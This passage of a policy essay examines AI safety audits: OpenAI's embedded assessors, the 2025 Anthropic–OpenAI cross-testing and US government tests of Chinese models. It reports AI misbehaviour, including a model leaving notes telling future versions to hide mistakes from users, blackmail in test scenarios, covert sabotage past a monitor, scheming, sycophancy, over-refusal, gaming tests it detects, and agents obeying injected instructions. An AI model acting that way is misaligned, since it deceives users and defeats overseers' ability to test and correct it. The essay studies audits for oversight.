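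| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and separately the quality of its monitoring | Saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with records of its behaviour |
| Transluce | Gaps in the tests OpenAI runs on models after training | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, and how to correct unwanted behaviour | Internal models and systems |

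The three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research announced plans for a much larger assessment, with six people sent for four months.

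OpenAI nevertheless controls much of what the assessors can do. It chose the four groups, and Mother Jones reports that in many cases it also approves the individual members of their teams. It supplies the computing power and tools for Apollo's tests. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run the agreement covers, and OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed in October. OpenAI's own researchers are the main readers of Goodfire's work, and Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's task looked much like contract work. He also passed on a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined, which at least suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

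All four can publish their findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information. Apollo's terms are the most detailed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. If OpenAI removes some of the evidence, Apollo can explain how this weakens its conclusions.

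Conversations with staff are subject to a stricter rule. For example, if an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that OpenAI left a training run out of its records, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain what it therefore could not conclude. A rival would then know that there was a gap and roughly where it was. This may be the most useful part of the agreement for a rival, because a company with something to hide would find it harder to get a report with no gaps.

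Apollo's pilot falls between assurance levels AAL-1 and AAL-2. Four months inside the company with access to training data is more than AAL-1 requires. But AAL-2 auditors would also see records of computing use and management decisions, and neither is on OpenAI's list for the first stage of Apollo's work. Even at AAL-2, auditors assume that nobody is trying to deceive them.

### The quarrel over access

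Critics immediately said that the assessors did not have the access an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of them could read OpenAI's internal messaging system and that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to staff at all, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

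OpenAI had also recently fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна reports in *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* that the company dismissed several researchers for passing confidential information to METR. The three said they worried that OpenAI was backing away from its promise, and Korbak called the phrase "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

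Both accounts could be true, since a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule while retreating from a pledge. For someone reading the assessors' reports, the reason for the dismissals matters less than their likely effect on the employees who remain. An engineer who has seen colleagues lose their jobs will probably be careful about what she tells an outsider, even if she is on the approved list, so her silence would be weak evidence that there was nothing to report.

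In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, publicly complained that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI planned to give at the start. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports Chen as saying that the evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, transcripts, monitoring tools and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

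Neither man named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot tell exactly where the limit lies. The two descriptions are largely compatible, though, because the largest run of its kind may be very important and still be only one part of one model's training. Researchers at Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report an inconclusive result.

Anthropic's arrangements have caused less argument. РБК-Україна credits it with starting the practice by giving METR's researchers employee-level access. METR had earlier reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its models might commit sabotage, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's later criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows that an invited assessor can publish unwelcome findings. However, Anthropic's redactions show that broad access for assessors does not guarantee equally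 broad publication.

### What a rival could learn from the reports

These assessments mostly concern obedience. OpenAI said its first round would focus on alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend, and on safeguards. The four claims Apollo is testing all concern subversion, which it describes as a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control mechanisms. Apollo wants to know whether training rewards subversion, whether hard tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during use inside OpenAI, and whether someone reading the model's reasoning could spot it.

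Even a good result on obedience will need careful reading. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and reported in *Scheming research* that it found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. That is reassuring only if the comparison models were safe. According to UA.News, OpenAI said that the same model began during training to leave notes advising its future versions to hide mistakes from users. Apollo and OpenAI have also found that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

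The embedded assessors may come across dangerous abilities, but they are mainly looking for misbehaviour, so a rival would learn less about what the systems can do. Some of that information comes instead from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests OpenAI's models for skills relevant to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons.

Outside assessors hardly examine companies' intentions towards competitors. Suppose OpenAI ordered a model to break into a competitor's network, and the model did so and logged every step honestly. The model would not have subverted anything, and all four of Apollo's claims could still hold. Apollo might find evidence of such a plan by chance in the training data, but its agreement limits it to particular claims, models and periods. This narrow scope fits the purpose OpenAI has long given for outside assessment. OpenAI's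 *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined it as evaluation that confirms, or adds evidence to, claims about safety. OpenAI makes those claims itself, and it has no commercial reason to claim that it means its rivals no harm.

METR's focus on the largest reinforcement learning run is a sensible defence against portfolio blindness, the risk that assessors miss hidden systems. That run is likely to produce one of OpenAI's most capable models, and auditing that model is much better than auditing a polished public chatbot. But an operator preparing an attack might not need its largest run. It could give an existing model a shorter course of training in hacking, and an assessor who could see only the largest run would have no reason to notice.

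The conclusions will also go out of date quickly. Apollo's team stays for four months and examines agreed periods, and the models will keep changing after it leaves. OpenAI calls this a first phase and says it plans longer engagements.

### When proof of obedience is bad news

An obedient system is only as safe as the operator who commands it, and a simple calculation shows when that should alarm a rival. Let *r* be the probability that the system obeys its operator and *p* the probability that the operator is expansionist and would order an attack. Suppose that a disobedient system causes an accident that hurts the rival, whoever runs it, and that it is useless for a planned attack. The rival's expected loss is then:

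*(1 − r) × loss from an accident + r × p × loss from an attack*

Suppose the rival would lose 1 from an accident and 5 from a deliberate attack, and a favorable audit raises its estimate of *r* from 0.5 to 0.95. If the rival puts the chance *p* that the operator is expansionist at 0.5, the audit raises its expected loss from 1.75 to about 2.4. If it puts *p* at only 0.1, its expected loss falls from 0.75 to about 0.5. The audit raises the expected loss whenever *p* is above 0.2, which is the loss from an accident divided by the loss from an attack.

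The same audit can therefore calm a rival that was already fairly trusting but frighten a suspicious one. This is a problem for anyone hoping that audits will slow a race, because the suspicious rival is the one that needs calming.

The result depends heavily on how bad an accident could be. People who fear that an uncontrolled AI could do catastrophic damage would estimate a greater loss from an accident than from any attack. The dividing line would then be above 1, and proof of obedience would reassure even the most suspicious rival. The calculation also leaves out agreements between rivals. An operator that cannot control its systems cannot keep an agreement about how to use them, so two rivals who wanted to agree on limits would both need obedient systems first.

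Assessors could make their results more useful to a rival by testing what a model refuses to do for its own developer. Suppose OpenAI's most capable model refused to attack a competitor's network even when OpenAI's staff ordered it to. If OpenAI were security-seeking, it would lose little by letting the assessors publish that result. If it were expansionist, it would not want such a model, or would have to keep a second one without the restriction. The test would be informative only if the assessors could also rule out a second model, which they cannot currently do.

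### Reading the reports from Beijing

Anthropic would be in a relatively good position to judge a METR report on OpenAI. METR has worked inside Anthropic, so Anthropic knows how thoroughly METR's researchers investigate and how they respond to pressure. But sharing an assessor could also let secrets leak from one company to the other, as Brundage and colleagues mention.

A Chinese company reading the same report would lack that experience. It would know that an American company had picked the assessors and that the American government had backed the underlying accord. It might remember that in June 2026 the American government approved the roughly 20 customers who could initially use GPT-5.6 Sol. Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) also reports that Anthropic took two new models offline that month to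 comply with a directive barring foreign nationals from using them. OpenAI said it regarded its own restriction as temporary, but while such rules apply, a Chinese reader cannot repeat even the simplest of the assessors' tests.

OpenAI's own language would not help reassure someone in Beijing. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says that frontier AI development must happen in close collaboration with "allied governments" that have expertise in national security. A former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying service, signed the AI Evaluator Forum letter in a personal capacity. His experience may well make him a better judge of security, but someone in Beijing could still reasonably wonder whether people with that background would warn China about an American system built to attack it.

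Meinke's complaint shows that at least one senior assessor is willing to embarrass OpenAI. That should make a favourable report from Apollo more credible to anyone worried that Apollo was too friendly to its host, but it does not address the concern that American assessors want America to win.

A Chinese operator could reasonably trust the assessors more about accidents than about deliberate attacks. A system that escapes its developer's control could harm Americans as easily as others, so American assessors have their own reasons to look for that danger and report it. They also publish one report for everyone, so they could not falsely reassure Beijing about such a system without also misleading American customers and regulators. They have no comparable reason to tell China about a system that its developer controls and directs against Chinese networks, and some Americans would consider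 such a disclosure a betrayal.

Adding Chinese inspectors to the team would address this directly. Brundage and colleagues accept that an AAL-4 audit may need security-cleared people from several countries. They note that export controls may restrict which foreign nationals can see certain information, so an American company might need its government's permission before admitting Chinese inspectors.

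## Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models, 2025

A company that doubts an auditor can try to test its rival's models itself. In June and early July 2025, a year before the embedded assessors arrived, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Both published their results on 27 August. The companies have since replaced all of those models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The exchange is more useful as a trial of what competitors can learn about each other without an auditor.

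Even this trial had some outside help. In Anthropic's account, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) thanked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research for helping to arrange the trial. Apollo had also helped OpenAI design some of its tests.

### What each company could see

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models through the APIs that customers already paid to use. An API is a connection that lets a customer's software send questions to a model and receive its answers. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, too late to be included.

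The testers' main advantage over ordinary customers was that each company relaxed some of its safety filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The models themselves were the public ones, although Dataconomy (2025) described the testers as having access to versions with reduced safety measures. With fewer filters, testers could see how a model behaved on its own. The results therefore did not show how often the same request would succeed in ChatGPT or the Claude app, which have further protections.

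The arrangement did not cover training data, unreleased models or company records. Access was also slightly unequal, because OpenAI could quote the reasoning that Claude models wrote before answering, while Anthropic could not run tests that depended on reading a model's private reasoning. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with Anthropic's testing software.

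### Where each company's models did worse

Anthropic looked for bad behaviour in long, unusual conversations. A variant of Claude without the usual refusals played the user and made up the situations. Another copy of Claude scored the results, nearly always without information about which model it was scoring. Most of the scores come from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 longer ones.

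OpenAI (2025) focused on whether a model keeps to its original instructions when a user contradicts them, whether it resists tricks for extracting forbidden answers, whether it invents facts, and whether it schemes, for example by claiming to have finished an impossible task.

| Tester | What it tested | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping users do harm | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worst; o3 was cautious | Opus 4 sometimes helped but took more persuading; Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3 |
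| Anthropic | Refusing harmless requests | o3 did so in about 4% of extreme scenarios | Sonnet 4 did so in under 1% |
| Anthropic | Secret sabotage under the eye of a monitor | Succeeded less often | Succeeded more often |
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | o3 scored perfectly | Both scored perfectly |
| OpenAI | Resisting tricks | o3 and o4-mini did best; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst | Slightly behind o3 and o4-mini |
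| OpenAI | Answering factual questions without web search | Answered more, with more right and more wrong | Refused up to 70% of questions |
| OpenAI | Scheming, in 13 scenarios run 100 times each | o3 was among the best, o4-mini among the worst | Sonnet 4 was among the best, Opus 4 with reasoning among the worst |

The most alarming failures came from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. When the customer's settings encouraged it, they often gave detailed help with planning terrorist attacks and other serious crimes, and a direct request was usually enough. All the models except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and praise. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to end up encouraging users who seemed delusional.

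In a separate test, Anthropic put models in fictional situations where they could resort to blackmail. o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to alter the scenario for these two models, so their rates are not comparable with Claude's.

Sometimes it was unclear which model had done worse. When asked about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also gave more made-up ones. The ranking depends on whether a user cares more about getting an answer or avoiding a false one.

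Both companies warned against treating the exchange as a contest. Bowman and colleagues said the absolute scores from their simulated conversations meant little because they depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. OpenAI cautioned that its scenarios were deliberately difficult and did not represent ordinary use. heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* noted that the two reports were not directly comparable because each company used its own procedures.

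### Models that pass because the test went wrong

Each company knew its own models much better than its rival's. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and OpenAI's models had trouble using it. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the software's tools in about 6% of conversations, often by writing that they would use a tool and then stopping.

This affected the sabotage test, which gave a model a harmless main task and a harmful side task and checked whether it could do both without a second AI noticing. The Claude models succeeded much more often, so their raw scores made them look more dangerous. But Anthropic's software discarded the models' hidden reasoning between steps, and Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to how well each model could work under those conditions. If Anthropic had relied on the raw scores alone, it would have underestimated what OpenAI's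 models could do.

OpenAI had a similar problem. The Claude models sometimes resisted forbidden requests that the testers had translated into less common languages such as Guarani, but apparently only because the models did not understand the requests. A model that understood them might have complied.

A company may also test a rival's models for its own models' weaknesses instead of the rival's. In one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that people had developed by probing OpenAI's models for weak points, so it expected Claude to do well. Almost all of OpenAI's scheming scenarios came from work against its smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic had built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults. Each company was therefore good at finding faults that both companies' models shared, but might have missed faults that only the other's models had.

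These errors are dangerous for a counterpart worried about being attacked, because they make the other side look weaker or safer than it is. An outside auditor who can ask the developer's engineers why a model keeps failing is less likely to make them. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its 2026 assessors could see source code and talk to the engineers responsible when an evaluation required it.

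### Can a competitor be a fair examiner?

When two competitors test each other's models, each has a motive to find fault, but also a reason to soften its criticism, because the other is writing a report about it at the same time.

The published reports show little sign that either company was trying to make the other look bad. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were, overall, aligned as well as its own models or better. OpenAI's automatic scoring showed Claude behind o3 and o4-mini at resisting tricks, but its researchers read the answers themselves and decided that most of the gap came from scoring errors. These errors were more common for Claude because it often declined a request by steering the user elsewhere instead of bluntly refusing.

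An outsider has good reason to believe a company that praises a competitor at its own expense, but it is harder to rule out that the two companies were being polite to each other. They exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, which also let each see how harsh the other had been. OpenAI also presented Anthropic's criticisms alongside repeated assurances that GPT-5 had already improved on the same points.

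The tester itself can ignore most of these concerns. Anthropic knew what its own staff had found, whatever it chose to publish, and had no reason to wonder whether somebody had paid them to be lenient. An operator that tests a rival's models itself therefore doesn't have to discount the findings as it would those of an auditor it doubted.

A company that tests a rival's model also chooses what to test. OpenAI said that some of Anthropic's tests, such as those for whistleblowing, covered situations outside OpenAI's usual priorities. But neither company reported testing what a rival would most like to know, such as whether the other's model would help its developer break into a competitor's network.

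Even if they had asked, testing a public model could not have settled the matter. Suppose that 90% of security-seeking operators and 85% of expansionist ones sell a model that passes such tests, since both types want to avoid embarrassment. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06, even if the tester is honest. It raises the probability that the rival is security-seeking from 0.5 to about 0.51, whereas a pass from the doubtful auditor in the earlier example raised it to 0.61. These figures are again illustrative, but they show how an auditor of uncertain loyalty with access to the relevant evidence may be more useful than a trusted colleague who can test only the public model.

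Agreeing to the tests revealed little about either company's intentions, because even an expansionist company would lose almost nothing by letting a rival question a product it already sells. Anyone with an account can run many such tests without permission, as American government testers have done with Chinese models. Opening a nuclear plant to the other side's inspectors, as Argentina and Brazil do, gives away much more.

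| | The 2025 exchange | Apollo Research at OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who carried out the tests | A competitor's own staff | An outside group that OpenAI chose |
| What they could examine | Public models, with some filters relaxed | Selected models, some unreleased, with training data and records |
| Knowledge of the system | Limited to what a customer can learn, plus the rival's own expertise | Help from staff whom OpenAI has approved |
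| What the tested company risked | Little beyond what it already sold | Exposure of secrets, which it limits by contract |
| Who has most reason to believe the result | The tester | Readers who trust Apollo |

Direct testing is also hard to extend to more companies, for the reason given in the last row. A third company that doubted both OpenAI and Anthropic would have to test both itself. Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to remain a small part of their safety work because organising them takes so much effort. They thought it more practical for companies to publish their tests for others to use.

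That suggests the two approaches could be combined, with a counterpart writing the tests and an auditor running them on models the counterpart is not allowed to see. The counterpart would still have to trust the auditor to run the tests honestly, but not to choose them. It would also have to keep some tests secret until the auditor runs them, or the operator could train its models to pass them.

### The second agreement

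No second exchange between the two companies is publicly known. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan* included a post from March 2026 claiming that the companies had "just" tested each other, but the results were from summer 2025.

On 22 September 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described talks between the two companies on a more formal, legally binding agreement, citing the technology news site The Information. Each company would again have tested the other's commercial models through an API, and neither would have kept the other's data. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relayed a podcast's account that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

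The original article probably explains the conflict. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* placed the idea in "the recent past", before that summer's cybersecurity incidents, which fits a deal that had already lapsed better than one still under discussion. In both accounts, the planned access was no deeper than in 2025.

Ehsan suggests several obstacles, though he does not claim to know which mattered. A tester learns where its competitor's model fails. It can also practise distillation, training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. The ban on keeping data would have made distillation harder, but depending on its wording, it might also have stopped testers from keeping the conversations they needed to support a warning. A company that released a model after a rival's written warning could also face a much stronger lawsuit if something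 went wrong. That risk would give the warning some force, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the rival out.

In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed going much further, with xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies testing one another's models before release. According to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, he acknowledged that his competitors had not agreed. Testing before release would at least cover models not yet available to customers. But if each of the eight or nine companies relied only on tests by its own staff, every round of releases would require 56 or 72 separate tests.

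### Relations afterwards

Shortly after the 2025 tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying the company had broken Anthropic's ban on using Claude to improve competing products. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the tests and the cutoff were unrelated and that he expected competition to stay fierce. Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers involved, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access and hoped to make such testing more regular.

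The dispute shows how hard it is to separate inspection from competition. According to sources quoted in *Anthropic revokes OpenAI access to Claude*, OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety, including prompts about self-harm and defamation, and could use the results to adjust its own models. A company that carefully tests a rival's safeguards will often learn how to improve its own, so the rival cannot easily allow the testing without also helping a competitor.

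Neither company is known to have changed its view of the other's intentions because of the tests. Both published conclusions about the models but not about each other. Bowman and colleagues said they were not acutely concerned about high-stakes sabotage or loss of control by any of the models, partly because people had already been using them for some time. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings broadly matched its existing research priorities.

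Amodei criticised OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon in a staff memo that became public in March 2026, according to Palazzolo (2026) in *AI Agenda*. That September, Nolan (2026) still called OpenAI Anthropic's "bitter rival". Both companies had by then paused some of their training, though each did so because of incidents involving its own models.

By mid-September Anthropic and OpenAI were cooperating again. Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet* reports that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, said that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not think the companies needed an exemption from competition law. The earlier exchange may have made this easier, since some of the researchers already knew one another, but given the timing, the attack on Hugging Face in July is the more likely cause.

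## American government tests of Chinese models

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models by agreement, but the American government has tested Chinese models without asking their developers. It can do so because the developers publish them as open weights, the files that make up a trained model, which anyone can download and run. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce, runs the tests. It also examines OpenAI's models for dangerous skills. Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published at least five evaluations, covering models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

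### What CAISI found

The first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss) and one from Anthropic (Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark.

In one security test, CAISI tried to hijack AI agents by slipping them malicious instructions while they worked for a user. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to obey than agents based on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious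 requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

| Published | Chinese model | Ability | Security and censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks | Easy to hijack and jailbreak; repeated more Communist Party narratives |
| December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Heavily censored in Chinese, much less in English |
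| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind leading American models | Not covered |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Harder to hijack than other open-weight models; willing to write code for break-ins |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, well below the best American models | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks |

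CAISI (2026) estimated the eight-month gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro with a method borrowed from school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. The method assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. On the scale CAISI used, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, the extra 460 points give GPT-5.5 odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance.

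A single score doesn't show how much the gap between the two models varies by subject. V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems in one mathematics test, and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. But on a set of programming tasks, V4 Pro solved only 44%, while GPT-5.5 solved 78%. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's success rate on hacking challenges at 32%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

The gap in months also depends on the ability being tested. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall ability matched that of an American model released six months earlier, but its hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. The four-month gap is more relevant to the risk of a Chinese cyberattack.

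### Security and competition in the same report

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the first evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". He said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. In its summary, CAISI found that DeepSeek lagged in "performance, cost, security and adoption". Only one of these is about security, and an American company choosing a supplier might care about all four.

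For a government assessing whether China intends to harm it, many of the test results are reassuring or irrelevant. A rival whose models are worse at hacking is less dangerous. Weak defences against jailbreaks matter because criminals could exploit them, but they aren't evidence of malice, since a careless company in a hurry would ship the same weaknesses.

The findings on political content seem closer to evidence of intent. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones did, which might suggest an attempt to influence foreigners. But censorship for readers at home better explains what CAISI later found when it asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions. The model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. A propaganda campaign aimed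 at foreigners would presumably show the opposite pattern. This is only one model, however, so the explanation may not hold for every Chinese developer.

CAISI's mandate helps explain why it mixes these subjects. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study Chinese models, and CAISI's tasks include assessing foreign influence, security flaws and the state of international competition. NIST describes CAISI as a key part of NIST's efforts to advance American leadership in AI. Even the more technical assessment of GLM-5.2 includes Z.ai's revenue and stock-market value.

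Still, CAISI has published results that favour the Chinese side. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, although in 2025 it had found that an American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, and none of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried could hijack GLM-5.2. Publishing the favourable results makes CAISI's criticisms more believable, because a tester that wanted only to embarrass China would have left them out.

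### What a download can reveal

Open weights remove several problems that make audits hard to trust. The American government can test DeepSeek's models itself, so it does not have to rely on an auditor that DeepSeek might have chosen for being friendly. CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek and Z.ai models from Hugging Face, which hosts model files, and ran them on its own servers. The developers could not prepare a special version for the inspection or see the questions. A published file also stays the same, so a second team can repeat the test months later.

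The evaluation of Kimi K3 shows how much access to a model's weights helps testing. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 but did not plan to publish its weights until 27 July. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published their findings on 23 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way the model was hosted limited the evaluators to selected tests, and that they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark.

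They did find that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself once someone had given it initial access. In a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged step 28.5. No one was defending the simulated network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so these results do not show how the model would do against a well-guarded target.

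With the weights, a tester can examine a model more closely than the lowest assurance level requires, but learns almost nothing about the company. The tester cannot tell whether Z.ai has a stronger unreleased model, who else uses its technology, or what its staff have been told to build. These gaps matter to Congress. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with an annex on Zhipu, Z.ai's former name, and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. No test of GLM-5.2 could establish what connection, if any, the company has to that force.

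Ordinary evaluations may also miss differences in the behaviour and security of Chinese models, the committee's report warns. One reason is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may hide things from their testers. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes research in which Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level in a few months. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional.

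A developer that publishes its model's weights also loses one possible way to reassure a rival, which is to show that the model refuses to attack competitors even when the developer's own staff order it to. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can remove its refusals, and so can the developer. CAISI therefore treated its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model. The model refused most plainly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits without a stated malicious purpose.

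CAISI's 2026 safeguard tests are a reasonable way to find out what a criminal could do with a downloaded Chinese model, but a poor way to compare how responsible Z.ai and OpenAI are towards their own customers. CAISI ran the American models with the extra filters that their companies provide to the public. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any filters their companies add to their online services. CAISI acknowledges that tests of those services might give different results, especially on security.

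### Reactions in China and elsewhere

Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government is publicly known to have issued a technical rebuttal of these evaluations. DeepSeek's own report on V4 Pro was more favorable, with results close to those of American models released about two months earlier. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly, then found worse results on benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes it harder to accuse it of picking tests that DeepSeek would fail.

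Chinese media have tended to emphasise other measures. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, cited a Stanford report in which the leading American model was only 2.7% ahead in the Arena ratings in March 2026. The article also compared prices, which favour DeepSeek.

Some Chinese readers see American warnings as part of a campaign to hold China back. In September 2026 the website 虎嗅网 published *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a translation of a report on Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The translator argued in the introduction that the alleged security threats were ultimately a way to lobby the American government to suppress China, and told readers that the report did not represent objective facts. The think tank, which is separate from CAISI, wanted the Commerce Department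 to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. Anyone who accepts the translator's argument would probably dismiss those assessments too.

Western readers also had doubts. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. It read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap between the two countries, while an independent index from Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady one. The difference may not be a sign of bias, because the two organisations use different tests and scales. CAISI also claims less in its text than its chart suggests, saying only that American models tend to lead by roughly eight months.

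### Chinese tests of American models

In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, have published risk assessments of American and Chinese models. In 2025 the laboratory tested models from both countries for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that none had crossed its most serious thresholds. The laboratory treated dangerous AI as a common problem, whereas Lutnick presented CAISI's tests as a contest. An American reader might find that reassuring, but might also suspect a Chinese laboratory of being lenient with Chinese companies.

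The Chinese government is also building its own safety benchmark, concerned with problems such as data leaks and invented facts (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). These are mainly risks to users, so a benchmark for them would reveal little about whether an American model could help attack China.

Chinese testers also cannot examine the best American models as freely as American testers examine Chinese ones, even though China may have more to fear from the other country's models. They can download gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with open weights, but the strongest American models, which they would most like to examine, are closed. To test one of those, they need an account with an American company, which can see their questions, change the model or cut them off. The American restrictions of June 2026 showed that the government can also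 shut foreigners out of new models altogether.

Chinese readers can learn how well American models hack from CAISI's reports on Chinese models. CAISI switched off the American companies' extra filters to measure their models' full capabilities, and published the results for comparison. On one benchmark, the most capable American models gained full control of a program in 20 of 41 attempts on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The figures were meant to show how far Kimi K3 trailed the American models, but a Chinese official could also read them as a warning.

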